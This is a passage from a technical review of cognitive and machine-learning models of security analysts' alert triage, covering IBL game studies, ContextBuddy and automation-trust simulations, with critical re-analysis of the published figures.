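The model uses symbolic deep learning, which starts with single features, such as a country or a port, and builds combinations of features that occur together. It then learns which combinations go with which decision. ACT-R's activation rule keeps the number of combinations manageable by favouring features that have come up recently or often. The model stores patterns such as "Russia, at night", whereas an IBL model stores individual alerts with their outcomes. An analyst could look up these patterns to see why the model highlighted an alert.

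The symbolic model was correct on 86.4% of the test alerts, compared with 77.6% for a conventional neural network trained on the same decisions and 71.3% for the remaining participants. The symbolic model's d′ fell from 2.31 to 0.84, below the non-experts' 1.13, when it had only the 160 expert decisions from the smallest batch. A model of the previous shift would therefore need a fair number of decisions from that shift.

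The model learned from the experts' decisions, not from the correct answers, so it could have learned their mistakes too. Random slips should mostly cancel out across four people, but if all four misread a rule in the same way, the model would learn the misreading. Veksler and colleagues don't report whether the model repeated the experts' errors, but they expect less accurate experts to produce a less accurate model, and they stress the importance of choosing the right experts. That choice was easy in their task because the right answers followed fixed rules, which a few lines of code could have applied perfectly. Real alerts don't come with correct answers, so an organisation might have to choose its experts by seniority or reputation.

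In the published figures, the model and the non-experts tended to miss the same threats. The non-experts missed 27.5% of threats, based on their hit rate of 72.5% (the paper also gives a miss rate of 17.5%, which doesn't fit that hit rate). The model missed 20.4%. If these misses were unrelated, about 5.6% of threats would get past both, but 9.6% did, so the non-experts missed nearly half of the threats that the model missed. Some threats were probably hard for everyone, and the model's advice was least likely to help with those.

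Veksler and colleagues estimated the benefit of the advice without showing it to any participant. They assumed that non-experts would accept every highlighted alert as a threat and judge the others as before. Under this assumption, the hit rate rises from 72.5% to 90.4%, false alarms rise from 29.8% to 34.3%, and overall accuracy rises from 71.3% to 78.1%.

This assumes that people follow every highlight but show no automation bias when there is no highlight, which is an unlikely combination. If people stopped checking the alerts without highlights, they would reproduce the model's decisions. Their overall accuracy would be even higher, at 86.4%, because the model raises few false alarms, but they would miss 20.4% of threats instead of 9.6%.

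### Learning which information analysts consult

Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) modelled an earlier part of the job: choosing what to look at before making a decision. Their assistant, ContextBuddy, learns from past investigations and suggests which kinds of information to consult about a new alert, such as packet counts or the contents of the traffic, but it does not recommend a verdict.

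Singh and colleagues had no records of real investigations, so they used reinforcement learning to train software agents to act as analysts. Each agent started with a few facts about an alert and could request more information, one category at a time. A separate classifier then turned what the agent had gathered into a verdict. Agents earned rewards for correct and confident verdicts. They also gained 0.2 points for each new category they consulted and lost only 0.02 for the request. This usually rewarded them for gathering more information, whereas analysts with thousands of alerts waiting have an incentive to gather less.

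ContextBuddy learned from these agents by imitation. Singh and colleagues tried three methods:

- Behaviour cloning learns to predict the analyst's next step directly from examples.
- Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning works out what rewards would explain the analyst's steps, and learns to pursue those rewards.
- Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains one network to produce investigations and another to distinguish them from the analyst's. The first network improves by becoming harder to tell apart.

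GAIL worked best, so Singh and colleagues used it in the remaining experiments.

In the simulations, an agent reached its own verdict, added the information ContextBuddy suggested, and switched to the new verdict only if the classifier was more confident in it. This raised F1, a score that combines precision with the share of attacks caught, by 2.5% on one network dataset and 9% on the other.

In about 15 cases, however, an agent changed a correct verdict to a wrong one after a suggestion. Eleven of these changes created false alarms, and four turned a detected attack into a miss. These cases were few, given that the tests used 1,000 new alerts from each data set. The extra information had made the classifier more confident in the wrong answer, and the agents always chose the answer with the higher confidence. This differs from automation bias in the usual sense, where a check is skipped,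 because the agents got a worse result after checking more than before.

Singh and colleagues then ran a study with 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an IDS. Each person classified four alerts in each of three conditions. Every condition included AI-generated explanations, so even the first column of the table doesn't show unaided work.

| | All information | ContextBuddy's selection only | ContextBuddy's selection, with the option to change it |
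|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Average time per alert | 187 seconds | 142 seconds | 183 seconds |
| Correct on alerts chosen as false alarms | 0% | 53.8% | 0% |
| Correct on alerts chosen as misses | 84.6% | 92.3% | 61.5% |

The improvement from 65.4% to 86.5% is 11 more correct decisions out of 52. Much of the improvement came from false alarms. Each set of four alerts included one harmless event that a classifier had wrongly judged to be an attack. None of the 13 people judged that event correctly when they could see all the information, but 7 did when they saw only ContextBuddy's selection.

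The benefit disappeared when people could change the selection. Participants felt as if they had two versions of ContextBuddy that sometimes disagreed, and they settled the disagreements in different ways. This condition always came last, so tiredness may also have contributed. The study didn't record people's decisions before each suggestion, so we can't tell whether anyone gave up a correct answer, as the agents had.

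### Imitation compared with memory

In an IBL model, one surprising outcome can change the next prediction, and older cases fade. ContextBuddy stores only a policy, not individual cases. The policy is a rule, held in the weights of a neural network, that gives the next step at any point in an investigation. ContextBuddy learned it from batches of 300 investigations, each with about nine steps. Nothing in the policy fades, and if analysts change their habits, ContextBuddy won't adapt until someone retrains it.

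The two approaches also treat mistakes differently. An IBL model can predict that an analyst will dismiss a real attack because the last few similar alerts were false alarms. Singh and colleagues assume that analysts behave rationally and try to maximise their rewards. They also pool several analysts, which tends to average out individual habits. These choices are reasonable for an assistant, and on some tests ContextBuddy did better than the agents it had learned from, but a model meant to predict analysts should reproduce their mistakes.

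Neither ContextBuddy nor the symbolic model has passed that test. Veksler and colleagues compared their model's decisions on the fourth batch with the correct answers rather than with the four experts' choices. If the experts were still 88.3% correct on that batch, the model's 86.4% accuracy would be compatible with agreement on anywhere from about 75% of the alerts, if their mistakes never overlapped, to about 98%, if they made mostly the same mistakes.

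### Using simulated analysts to test alert tools

An imperfect model of an analyst may still be useful for testing tools and policies. Veksler, Buchler and colleagues (2018) argue in *Simulations in Cyber-Security* that it would be irresponsible to loosen security rules on a live network just to see how vulnerable it became, but that a simulation carries no such risk. They also note that academic groups build most cognitive models but rarely have access to security experts, and that existing models of analysts use abstract scenarios.

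A simulated analyst is only informative if its behaviour isn't simply assumed. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, compared three ways of displaying alerts, using a fixed rule in place of an analyst for each. With the basic display, the rule escalates an alert if the detector is at least 50% confident that it is real. With a badly calibrated confidence score on show, the rule requires 70%. With the display they recommend, it requires only about 9%, which follows from assuming that a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm:

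Threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss) = 1 / (1 + 10) ≈ 0.09

Chowdhury and Tanvir report that the badly calibrated display leads to more missed attacks. But the first two rules use the same scores, and raising the threshold from 50% to 70% can never catch more attacks, so the direction of the result was certain before the simulation began. The simulation does not test whether real analysts would demand 70% confidence after seeing such a display. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a study with people but have not yet run it.

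Some systems take over part of analysts' work by learning to imitate their decisions. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) describes one, Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT), that automatically dismisses clearly harmless alerts and prioritizes critical ones. *CORTEX* (2025) lists AACT among systems reported to reduce analysts' work while missing few threats.

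If analysts have repeatedly dismissed one kind of attack by mistake, AACT could learn to dismiss it too. This could do more harm than the same error in a system that only highlights alerts, because an analyst may never see the alerts that AACT closes. A test that treated the analysts' decisions as correct would count these mistaken dismissals as successes.

Language models can now carry out much more of an investigation than the earlier simulated analysts could. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which an AI agent starts with a single alert and searches a live system of security records for evidence before dismissing or escalating the alert. This is much closer to an analyst's work than labelling events from four coded cues. However, the benchmark tests how well agents do the job, and an agent that does it well could still predict a tired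 analyst's decisions poorly.

Working analysts have used similar tools. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion that gathers evidence and drafts reports in a security operations centre, while analysts make the final decision. Experienced analysts could choose to use it during the last four months of the study, and the researchers told them to treat its output as decision support, not as authoritative. Analysts who use a companion like this spend less time choosing what to look at and more time judging the reports it drafts. A memory model of their decisions would need instances that record what earlier reports looked like and whether they turned out to be right.

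## Intrusion alerts that are right 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the time

One way to test a memory model is to give people alerts of known accuracy, let them learn from the results, and compare their choices with the model's. In 2016, Varun Dutt, Frederic Moisan and Cleotilde Gonzalez collected such data with a two-player game in which one person attacks a network and the other defends it, with or without an intrusion detection system (IDS). In *Learning About the Effects of Alert Uncertainty in Attack and Defend Decisions* (2020), Aggarwal, Moisan and colleagues fitted instance-based learning (IBL) models to those data and then tested one of the models on new players.

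### The game

On each trial, the attacker first decides whether to attack. If there is an IDS, it then either raises an alert or reports that there is no threat, which counts here as silence. The defender sees this message, but not the attacker's choice, and decides whether to defend. The payoffs in points are:

| | Defender defends | Defender doesn't defend |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Attacker −5, defender +5 | Attacker +10, defender −15 |
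| No attack | Attacker 0, defender −5 | Attacker 0, defender 0 |

After each trial, each player sees what the other did, what both earned and what the IDS reported. The defender therefore always learns whether the message was right, whereas real analysts often don't.

Each pair played 100 trials in one of four conditions. An IDS with 90% accuracy misses 10% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 10% of trials without an attack. The last column of the table gives the defend rate at the Nash equilibrium, where neither player could gain by changing strategy alone.

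| Condition | Pairs | Defend rate | Defend rate at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| No IDS | 20 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| IDS with 10% accuracy | 25 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| IDS with 50% accuracy | 29 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| IDS with 90% accuracy | 26 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

Attack rates were similar in all four conditions. Aggarwal and colleagues write that attackers held back when the IDS was 90% accurate, but that contradicts the result they report.

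Defenders defended least with an IDS that was right 90 per cent of the time, more with one that was right 10 per cent of the time, and most with one that was right 50 per cent of the time. This order makes sense once we work out when defending is the better choice.

### When defending pays

Let p be the chance of an attack. The average payoffs for the defender are:

Defending: 5p − 5(1 − p) = 10p − 5

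Not defending: −15p

Defending is better when 10p − 5 > −15p, that is, when p > 0.2. The threshold is low because the loss from missing an attack is three times the loss from defending when there is none.

Suppose that attacks occur on exactly 20% of trials. Without an IDS, it makes no difference what the defender does, since every strategy loses 3 points per trial on average. With a 90% accurate IDS, Bayes' rule gives the chance of an attack after an alert:

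P(attack | alert) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

After silence, the chance is 0.02 / 0.74, or about 0.03. The defender should therefore defend after every alert and never after silence, which means defending on 26% of trials. This strategy gains 0.2 points per trial instead of losing 3.

A 10% accurate IDS raises an alert on only 10% of attacks but on 90% of harmless trials. The two probabilities simply change places:

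P(attack | silence) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

P(attack | alert) = (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.03

An IDS that is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one that is right 90% of the time, provided that the defender takes each message to mean its opposite. A 50% accurate IDS is useless because the chance of an attack stays at 20% whatever it reports, so it makes sense that people defended about as often with it as with no IDS.

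Participants learned to reverse the messages to some extent. With the 10% accurate IDS, they defended more often after silence than after an alert. As accuracy rose, they defended more after alerts and less after silence. In their discussion, Aggarwal and colleagues write that compliance and reliance (in the narrow sense) both increased as the IDS became less accurate, but these results suggest the opposite.

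If attacks occurred on 20% of trials, a defender who followed every message from the 90% accurate IDS would defend on 26% of trials, close to the observed 29%. A defender who did the opposite of every message from the 10% accurate IDS would also defend on 26%, but defenders in that condition defended on 46%. Perhaps people find it harder to learn that a warning means safety than that it means danger, but the averages alone don't show this, because a defender who ignored the messages half the time could also defend on 46% of trials.

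The equilibrium rates are lower still because they assume that attackers adapt. An attack loses 3.5 points on average against a defender who follows every message from a 90% accurate IDS, so a sensible attacker would mostly stop. At equilibrium, attacks occur on about 3% of trials. Because harmless trials are so common, 20% of alerts are real, which is exactly the point at which defending after an alert stops being worthwhile. Real attackers did not adapt this far. In Aggarwal, Moisan and colleagues (2018), *Understanding Cyber Situational Awareness in a Cyber Security Game involving Recommendations*, memory models accounted for both players' choices in this kind of game better than the equilibrium did.

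A similar game without alerts also suggests that people respond to payoffs in the right direction but not far enough. Maqbool, Aggarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Cyber Security*, had 75 pairs play 50 trials each. When defenders lost 5 points for either missing an attack or defending needlessly, they defended on 46% of trials. Raising the penalty for needless defence to 50 points reduced this to 31%, and raising the penalty for a miss to 50 points increased it to 62%. With the higher penalty for needless defence, defending is the better choice only when the chance of an attack is above 83%. Attackers attacked on 45% of those trials, so the best response to that rate was never to defend. With the higher penalty for a miss, the threshold is 8% and attackers attacked on 24% of trials, so the best response was always to defend.

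### A model with the alert and a model without it

Aggarwal and colleagues built two IBL models for each player. One stores what the players did and the outcome, and they fitted it to the condition without an IDS. The other also stores the IDS message, and they fitted it separately to each of the three conditions with an IDS.

Both models use the usual blending method, but their activation equation has no similarity term. An alert could therefore affect their choices only if they restricted their search to instances with the same message. The article doesn't state whether they did.

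The fitting procedure adjusted four numbers for each player in each condition: decay, noise, and the values of two starting instances. It used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of a set of trial solutions and recombines them, to bring the simulated players' average attack and defend rates as close as possible to the human ones. The three IDS conditions therefore used 24 fitted numbers to match six group averages, although in principle the target was how those averages changed over the 100 trials.

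Aggarwal and colleagues define the error as the squared difference between the model's rate and the human rate, averaged over trials. However, some of the reported errors seem too small for that, such as the 0.0001 for defenders in the 50% condition. With 29 human and 29 simulated defenders, one person's choice moves the rate by 3.4 percentage points, so an error of 0.0001 would require the number who defended to be identical in both groups on roughly nine trials in ten. The published errors were more likely calculated from rates over the whole game, in which case a model could score well even if it learned at the wrong speed.

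### A test on new players

To test the model that stores alerts, Aggarwal and colleagues recruited 136 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, all with backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and put them in 68 pairs. Of these, 22 pairs had an IDS that was 10% accurate, 21 had one that was 50% accurate and 25 had one that was 90% accurate. The payoffs and number of trials were the same as before, but the IDS worked on only half the trials, chosen at random. For each accuracy level, the researchers used the model's parameter values from the earlier condition with the same accuracy.

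The table gives the square root of each published error, which is the typical difference between the model's rate and the human rate, in percentage points.

| IDS accuracy | Defend rate, original data | Defend rate, new test | Attack rate, original data | Attack rate, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 15 | 10 | 17 |
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 or less |
| 90% | 8 | 16 | 7 | 20 |

The model predicted the 50% condition well. In the other two conditions, it predicted too little attacking and too little defending.

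The model's success in the 50% condition is less impressive than it looks, because a 50% accurate IDS gives the defender no information. Switching it off on half the trials should hardly change how people play, so this condition nearly repeated the original experiment. The new test differed substantially from the original only in the 10% and 90% conditions, where removing the message takes away useful information, and the model failed in both.

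Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that people relied less on the IDS when it was available only some of the time, so decay and noise values from the earlier experiment no longer fitted. A simpler explanation for the defend rates may be that people played the trials without an IDS much as they did in the original condition without one. If so, the new defend rates should be close to the average of the original rates with and without an IDS, which is about 0.55, 0.62 and 0.46 for accuracies of 10%, 50% and 90%. The results roughly fit this pattern, since people defended about equally often in the 10% and 50% conditions and less often in the 90% condition. This would also explain why a model fitted only to trials with an IDS predicted too little defending. A fairer test would have used the model without alerts on the trials without alerts, although that model had already been off by about 17 points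 on the defend rate it was fitted to.

### Average rates and responses to alerts

A more serious problem is that the model poorly reproduced how people responded to alerts, even in the original data. Aggarwal and colleagues compared how often simulated and human defenders defended after an alert and after no alert. The model's rates were typically off by about 28 percentage points in the original data and 23 in the new test, although it had matched the overall defend rates in the original data to within 8 points.

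This failure matters more than the failure on new players for anyone who wants to predict responses to alerts. A model that predicts those responses correctly but gets the overall rate wrong may only need an adjustment for how often alerts occur. If the predicted responses are wrong, a correct overall rate gives no useful information about how people treat the machine.

Two hypothetical defenders each use a 90% accurate IDS and face 20 attacks in 100 trials. The IDS raises 26 alerts, of which 18 are real. One defender follows every message, while the other ignores them and defends on 26 trials chosen at random.

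| | Follows every message | Defends at random |
|---|---|---|
| Trials defended | 26 | 26 |
| Defended after an alert | 100% | 26% |
| Defended after silence | 0% | 26% |
| Attacks stopped | 18 | about 5 |
| Points | +20 | about −300 |

A model of the defender who guesses would match the overall rate of the defender who follows every message perfectly, but its prediction of what that second defender does after an alert would be off by 74 percentage points.

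The model did match how often attackers attacked on trials with and without an alert, with a typical error of about 7 points in the original data. But this doesn't show that it captured any response to alerts, because attackers choose before the IDS reports. The share of alerts that coincide with an attack follows from the attack rate and the IDS's accuracy, by the same Bayes' rule as above, so any model with roughly the right attack rate would also match these results.

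Aggarwal and colleagues give two reasons why the model matched defenders' responses poorly. First, they fitted it to people's overall rates, not to their separate responses to alerts and to silence. Second, the model stores only the message, whereas people may remember how accurate they expect the IDS to be.

The first reason is convincing. The second is harder to judge, because a model that compared outcomes separately for cases with and without an alert could learn to do the opposite of what a 10% accurate IDS indicates, without representing its accuracy. Refitting the same model to the responses and checking whether it still fails would test the second reason.

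Refitting a model doesn't always help. Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood*, modelled people who guessed whether a hidden number was above or below 5. Their memory model retrieved the most active past guess, repeated it if it had won money, and otherwise switched. With suitable decay and noise, it matched how often one participant repeated a guess overall. But the model had trouble reproducing that this participant repeated guesses more often after losing than after winning. When Stocco and colleagues fitted the responses to wins and losses together, the likelihood of the participant's results rose from 0.007 to 0.028, which was still poor. They concluded that the model was a bad account of that person.

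Where a model is simple enough, Stocco and colleagues recommend fitting it trial by trial. The likelihood is then the product of the probabilities that the model gave to each choice the person actually made, taking into account everything that had happened before:

Likelihood = P(choice 1) × P(choice 2 | trial 1) × P(choice 3 | trials 1 and 2) × …

For the earlier defender who follows every message, a model that defends 26% of the time, whether or not there is an alert, gives the 100 choices a likelihood of 0.26²⁶ × 0.74⁷⁴, or about 1 in 10²⁵. A model that defends after 95% of alerts and 2% of silences gives them a likelihood of 0.95²⁶ × 0.98⁷⁴, or about 0.06. Trial-by-trial choices therefore overwhelmingly favour the second model, even though both models have the same average rate of 26%.

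A model of responses also needs separate data on misses and false alarms. The accuracy settings in the game changed both together, so they can't show which kind of error changed people's behaviour. Aggarwal and colleagues propose modelling the two error rates separately. They cite work by Rebecca Wiczorek and Joachim Meyer suggesting that false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance in the narrow sense, while misses reduce only reliance.

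*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* compared a group whose alerts were 50% false with a group whose alerts were 86% false. The second group had 47% lower median precision and took 40% longer, but its sensitivity, the share of real alerts that people identified, was not significantly different. Since fewer of the second group's alerts were real, its precision would have been lower even if people had judged each alert just as well, so the difference in precision is also weak evidence about whether they had learned to respond differently.

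### What a decay of 9.90 means

The best-fitting values for the defender in the 90% condition were a decay of 9.90 and a noise of 3.65. The usual values are 0.5 and 0.25, which Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2021) used for models of six tasks in *SpeedyIBL*. Aggarwal and colleagues interpret the high decay as heavy reliance on recent events, and conclude that defenders relied more on recent alerts as alerts became more accurate.

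Decay can't show this on its own because, for instances that each occurred once, the weight given to recent ones depends on decay divided by temperature. Aggarwal and colleagues set the temperature at noise × √2, so a high noise value cancels much of the effect of a high decay:

90% condition: 9.90 / (3.65 × √2) = 9.90 / 5.16 ≈ 1.9

Usual values: 0.5 / (0.25 × √2) = 0.5 / 0.354 ≈ 1.4

The decay is about 20 times the usual value, but the ratio is only about a third higher. Aggarwal and colleagues don't calculate this ratio. The next table gives it for each defender, along with the weight of an experience four steps old relative to that of an experience one step old, both calculated from their published values.

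| Defender model | Decay | Noise | Decay / temperature | Relative weight after four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No IDS | 0.03 | 9.98 | 0.002 | almost 100% |
| 10% accuracy | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 74% |
| 50% accuracy | 8.34 | 2.90 | 2.0 | 6% |
| 90% accuracy | 9.90 | 3.65 | 1.9 | 7% |
| Usual values | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.4 | 14% |

On this measure, recency mattered slightly less at 90% accuracy than at 50%, although decay was higher at 90%. The low value at 10% accuracy still stands out. Decay alone is even more misleading for attackers. Without an IDS, their decay was 3.10, six times the usual value, but their noise was 7.10, so the ratio was only 0.3. In the 90% condition, their decay was 5.65, the lowest of the three IDS conditions, but their noise was just 0.19. At the resulting ratio of 21, an experience two steps old has less than a millionth of the weight of one that is one step old.

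A high noise value doesn't necessarily mean more erratic choices either, because the random part of activation and the temperature that divides it both grow in proportion to the noise. When each instance has occurred only once, doubling both decay and noise changes neither the retrieval probabilities nor their random variation.

The trade-off is incomplete when the same instance recurs, which happens constantly in this game because defending can only gain or lose 5 points. Suppose a defender has defended needlessly ten times in a row and then stops an attack. With the usual values and no noise term, the ten losses get 98% of the weight, and the blended value of defending is about −4.8. With the values from the 90% condition, the losses get only 21% and the blended value is about +2.9, because at a decay of 9.90 the ten losses count for barely more than a single loss two steps ago.

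The fitted values describe a defender who pays little attention to how often something has happened but still considers more than the last trial. An analyst who considered only the last trial would start trusting a poor detector again after one correct alert, even if it followed a long run of false alarms.

It is uncertain whether real defenders behave like this, because several estimates are close to the limits of the search. The search allowed decay and noise values up to 10 and starting values up to 15, and the estimates included a decay of 9.90, a noise of 9.98 and a starting value of 14.99 in different conditions. Wider limits might have produced larger estimates that fitted the averages about as well.

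Related studies interpret their fitted values in a similar way. Maqbool and colleagues found "excessive reliance on recency, frequency, and variability mechanisms" in their game without alerts. Aggarwal and Dutt, in *The role of information about opponent's actions and intrusion-detection alerts*, drew much the same conclusion from an experiment with 140 people. Participants again defended less often with an IDS than without one. A large decay value in such a model supports a claim about recency only after researchers have checked the accompanying noise value and how often the instances recur.

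## Choosing between a fast unreliable aid and a slow reliable one

The defenders in the last section could only learn how accurate their detector was overall. Some aids also display information, such as the age of their data, that suggests when they are likely to fail. *Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation* (Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues, 2020) models how people use such information to choose between a fast aid that is sometimes wrong and a slow one that never is. Lebiere and colleagues then used the same model to simulate the effects of tampering with the aids.

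### The search task

Sixteen people used COBALT (Cognitive Behavioral Analytics Testbed), a program for studying how people work with automation, to search aerial images for a red circle. Before each image opened, they had to choose one of two aids. The automated aid showed an arrow immediately, but the arrow pointed to the target on only 70% of trials. The other aid, labelled the commander, represented a human colleague. Its arrow always pointed to the target but took 5 seconds to appear. People could search by themselves while they waited.

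If someone followed a wrong automated arrow, it disappeared when they reached the false location. They could then search unaided or call the commander.

The screen also showed the age of the automation's data (1 to 36 hours), the number of sensors that had detected the target (1 to 3), or both. The automation failed whenever the data were more than 24 hours old or only one sensor had detected the target. Each person completed 143 trials in each of four conditions: age only, number only, both as text, and both as a graphic. Someone who worked out the rule could predict every failure when both cues were shown, but when only one was shown, they couldn't predict failures caused only by the other.

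### How the model chooses

Each instance records whether the aid was right and how long the search took. On each trial, the model blends past search times for each aid and picks the aid with the shorter expected time.

If the model picks the automation, it makes a second prediction by blending past reliability instead of past times. It follows the arrow only if it predicts that the arrow will be right.

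The model starts with three instances, which represent what people could have learned from the instructions and a few practice trials:

| Sensors | Age of data | Aid | Right? | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 hour | Automation | Yes | 3 seconds |
| 1 | 36 hours | Automation | No | 15 seconds |
| 2 | Medium | Commander | Yes | 8 seconds |

Suppose the first trial has three sensors and one-hour-old data. The first instance matches exactly, while the second is as different as possible on both cues. With a temperature of 1 and no noise, the second instance gets e^(−2), or about 0.14, times the weight of the first. The expected search time with the automation is therefore about 4.4 seconds, compared with 8 seconds for the commander, so the model selects the automation. With one sensor and 36-hour-old data, the expected time with the automation is about 13.6 seconds, so the model selects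 the commander.

These search times also give a standard for judging the choices. If the automation is right with probability p, its average search time is:

3p + 15(1 − p) = 15 − 12p

This is less than 8 seconds when p is above about 58%. Someone who ignored the cues should always choose the automation and would take 6.6 seconds on average, compared with 4.5 seconds for someone who used both cues perfectly.

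### Reliability ratings without a trust mechanism

The model has no variable for trust. At the end of each condition, Blaha and colleagues used it to estimate the automation's overall reliability by blending past outcomes. They specified no cues, so no experience counted more because it resembled a particular situation. They then compared these estimates with people's ratings of how often the automation had been right.

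| | Age | Number | Both, text | Both, graphic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human rating | 75% | 74% | 82% | 80% |
| Model's estimate | 77% | 80% | 80% | 81% |
| True reliability | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Both the people and the model overestimated the automation, and Blaha and colleagues suggest that such models could help designers compensate for human biases. But the model overestimated the automation because it learned only from the trials where it chose the automation, which tended to be those with good cues. On those trials, the automation was right 77% of the time with age alone, 79% with number alone and 82% with both cues. The model's estimates are close to these success rates.

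People may have overestimated for the same reason. Similarly, an analyst who opens only the most promising alerts could overestimate the detector.

The estimates are similar to the ratings, which supports the claim that calibration can emerge from ordinary learning, without a separate trust mechanism. The similarity is weaker evidence for this model of memory, because a learner that only counted how often the automation had worked when it was chosen would give nearly the same estimates.

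### One cue or two

Lebiere and colleagues report how often the model chose the automation, along with the positive and negative predictive power of its choices. Positive predictive power is how often the automation was right when the model chose it, and negative predictive power is how often the automation would have been wrong when the model passed it over. The last two rows of the table can be calculated from these figures.

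| Model's choices | Age | Number | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the automation | 72% | 67% | 82% |
| Positive predictive power | 77% | 79% | 82% |
| Negative predictive power | 48% | 48% | 81% |
| Called the commander when the automation would have failed | 45% | 53% | 49% |
| Called the commander when the automation would have worked | 21% | 25% | 5% |

The article reports a negative predictive power of 48% for the "Age and Text" conditions, but "Text" is almost certainly a misprint for "Number", because the same sentence gives 81% for Text. A value of 48% for Number also yields the correct overall reliability of 70%, whereas 48% for Text would yield about 77%.

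The second cue mainly stopped the model from calling the commander unnecessarily. With both cues, the model still chose the automation on about half of the trials where the automation was going to fail, so Lebiere and colleagues' conclusion that it used the commander much more accurately is true only of the calls it made. Given the search times above, the model would average about 6.4 seconds with one cue and 5.7 with both, so even with both cues it saved less than half the time it could have.

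People's positive predictive power was close to the model's in every condition. Their negative predictive power was also close with two cues, but higher than the model's with one cue. Blaha and colleagues suggest that people carried over what they had learned from other conditions, whereas the model started each condition afresh.

Alternatively, people may have learned a rule. Someone who called the commander only when there was one sensor would have a negative predictive power of 100%, because the automation always failed with one sensor. The same applies to data more than 24 hours old. The model can't represent a cut-off like this. It treats two sensors as halfway between one and three, so failures with one sensor also make it less likely to use the automation with two.

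The results for following the arrow are harder to interpret. When people chose the automation and then ignored its arrow, the arrow was wrong only about 25% of the time. But people mostly chose the automation when it was going to work, so ignoring arrows at random would have produced a similar figure.

The model's published figures for this stage are also inconsistent. With age alone, the arrow was right on 60% of the trials where the model followed it and 72% of those where it didn't, yet it was right on 77% of all the trials where the model chose the automation. An overall rate has to fall between the rates for its two parts. Averaging across simulated participants might explain some of the discrepancy, but these figures deserve little weight.

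### When the failures come early

Lebiere and colleagues next simulated an attacker who could disrupt the aids only occasionally. In one version, the attacker changed 10% of the automation's correct arrows to wrong ones, at random over the 143 trials. In another, the attacker changed 30% during the first third of the trials and none after that, so the expected number of failures was about the same. The table shows how often the model called the commander. Some of the published baseline rates differ by a percentage point from those given earlier.

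| Simulation | Age | Number | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tampering | 28% | 32% | 19% |
| Extra failures spread out | 40% | 40% | 27% |
| Extra failures early | 49% | 49% | 34% |
| Automation unusually good early | 16% | 22% | 13% |
| Commander fails early | 10% | 15% | 10% |

Early failures reduced use of the automation more than the same number of failures spread out. Concentrating the failures in the middle third gave results similar to spreading them out, so concentration alone doesn't explain the difference. Early on, the model has few good experiences stored to outweigh the bad ones. It also stores no new experiences of the automation while it is calling the commander, so low use after early failures can persist.

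Lebiere and colleagues call the response to spread-out failures quite rational because it was roughly proportional to the loss of reliability. However, the extra calls to the commander mostly wasted time. When both cues showed good values, the automation would still have been right 90% of the time, and even during the early attack it would have been right 70% of the time. Both rates are well above the 58% needed to make the automation the faster choice, so an ideal user would have kept choosing it on those trials.

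Averaging may also explain part of the difference between early and later failures. The rates are averaged over the whole block, so early failures have more trials in which to affect them than failures in the middle third do. No simulation put the failures in the last third, and the averages don't show how long the model took to recover.

The results for early failures are also inconsistent about the model's estimates of reliability. According to the article's text, these fell significantly in all conditions, but its table shows no fall, with estimates of 82%, 81%, 81% and 83%, compared with 77%, 80%, 80% and 81% without tampering. The table fits better with the reported positive predictive power, which rose slightly compared with spread-out failures. If the table is right, the model used the automation less while still rating it just as highly.

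The opposite kind of tampering made the automation perform unusually well early on, which raised its overall reliability from 70% to 77% and led the model to call the commander less often. Most of the calls it no longer made were on trials where the automation would normally have failed, so negative predictive power dropped. Lebiere and colleagues interpret this as overreliance caused by a good start. But some of those choices happened while the automation was performing better, so separate results for the later trials would have been more convincing.

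Making the commander unreliable early on had an even larger effect, although the automation's reliability did not change. On this account, people's reliance on a machine also depends on how well the alternative has worked. An analyst whose manual investigations keep failing might begin to accept a detector's output more readily, even if the detector has not improved.

### Human evidence on timing

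All these results are predictions. Lebiere and colleagues did not test any of them on people, but they propose human experiments on the conditions of greatest interest.

Experiments with other tasks partly support the prediction about early failures. *When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports that an early error caused a large and lasting drop in reliance on a predictive algorithm, while a late error had a smaller, temporary effect. The timing no longer mattered when people had more control over how to use the predictions. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 people judged 14 legal cases before and after receiving AI advice. Reliance dropped after early errors but not after late ones. It later recovered, so the damage from a bad start may not last long.

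Studies of trust ratings have found a different pattern. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 drivers in a simulated automated car that swerved into the next lane either early or late in the drive. Trust fell immediately and then fully recovered, regardless of when the car swerved. They also criticise an earlier study for adding up trust ratings over a whole session, because the total includes more of the recovery period after an early failure than after a late one. The block averages in the COBALT simulations have a similar problem.

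In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people each saw a classifier label 14 images, with at most one mistake, and then rated their trust in it. Trust was lowest, at 3.01 out of 5, when the mistake came last, compared with 3.11 when it came first. When the mistake at the end was severe, trust fell to 2.72.

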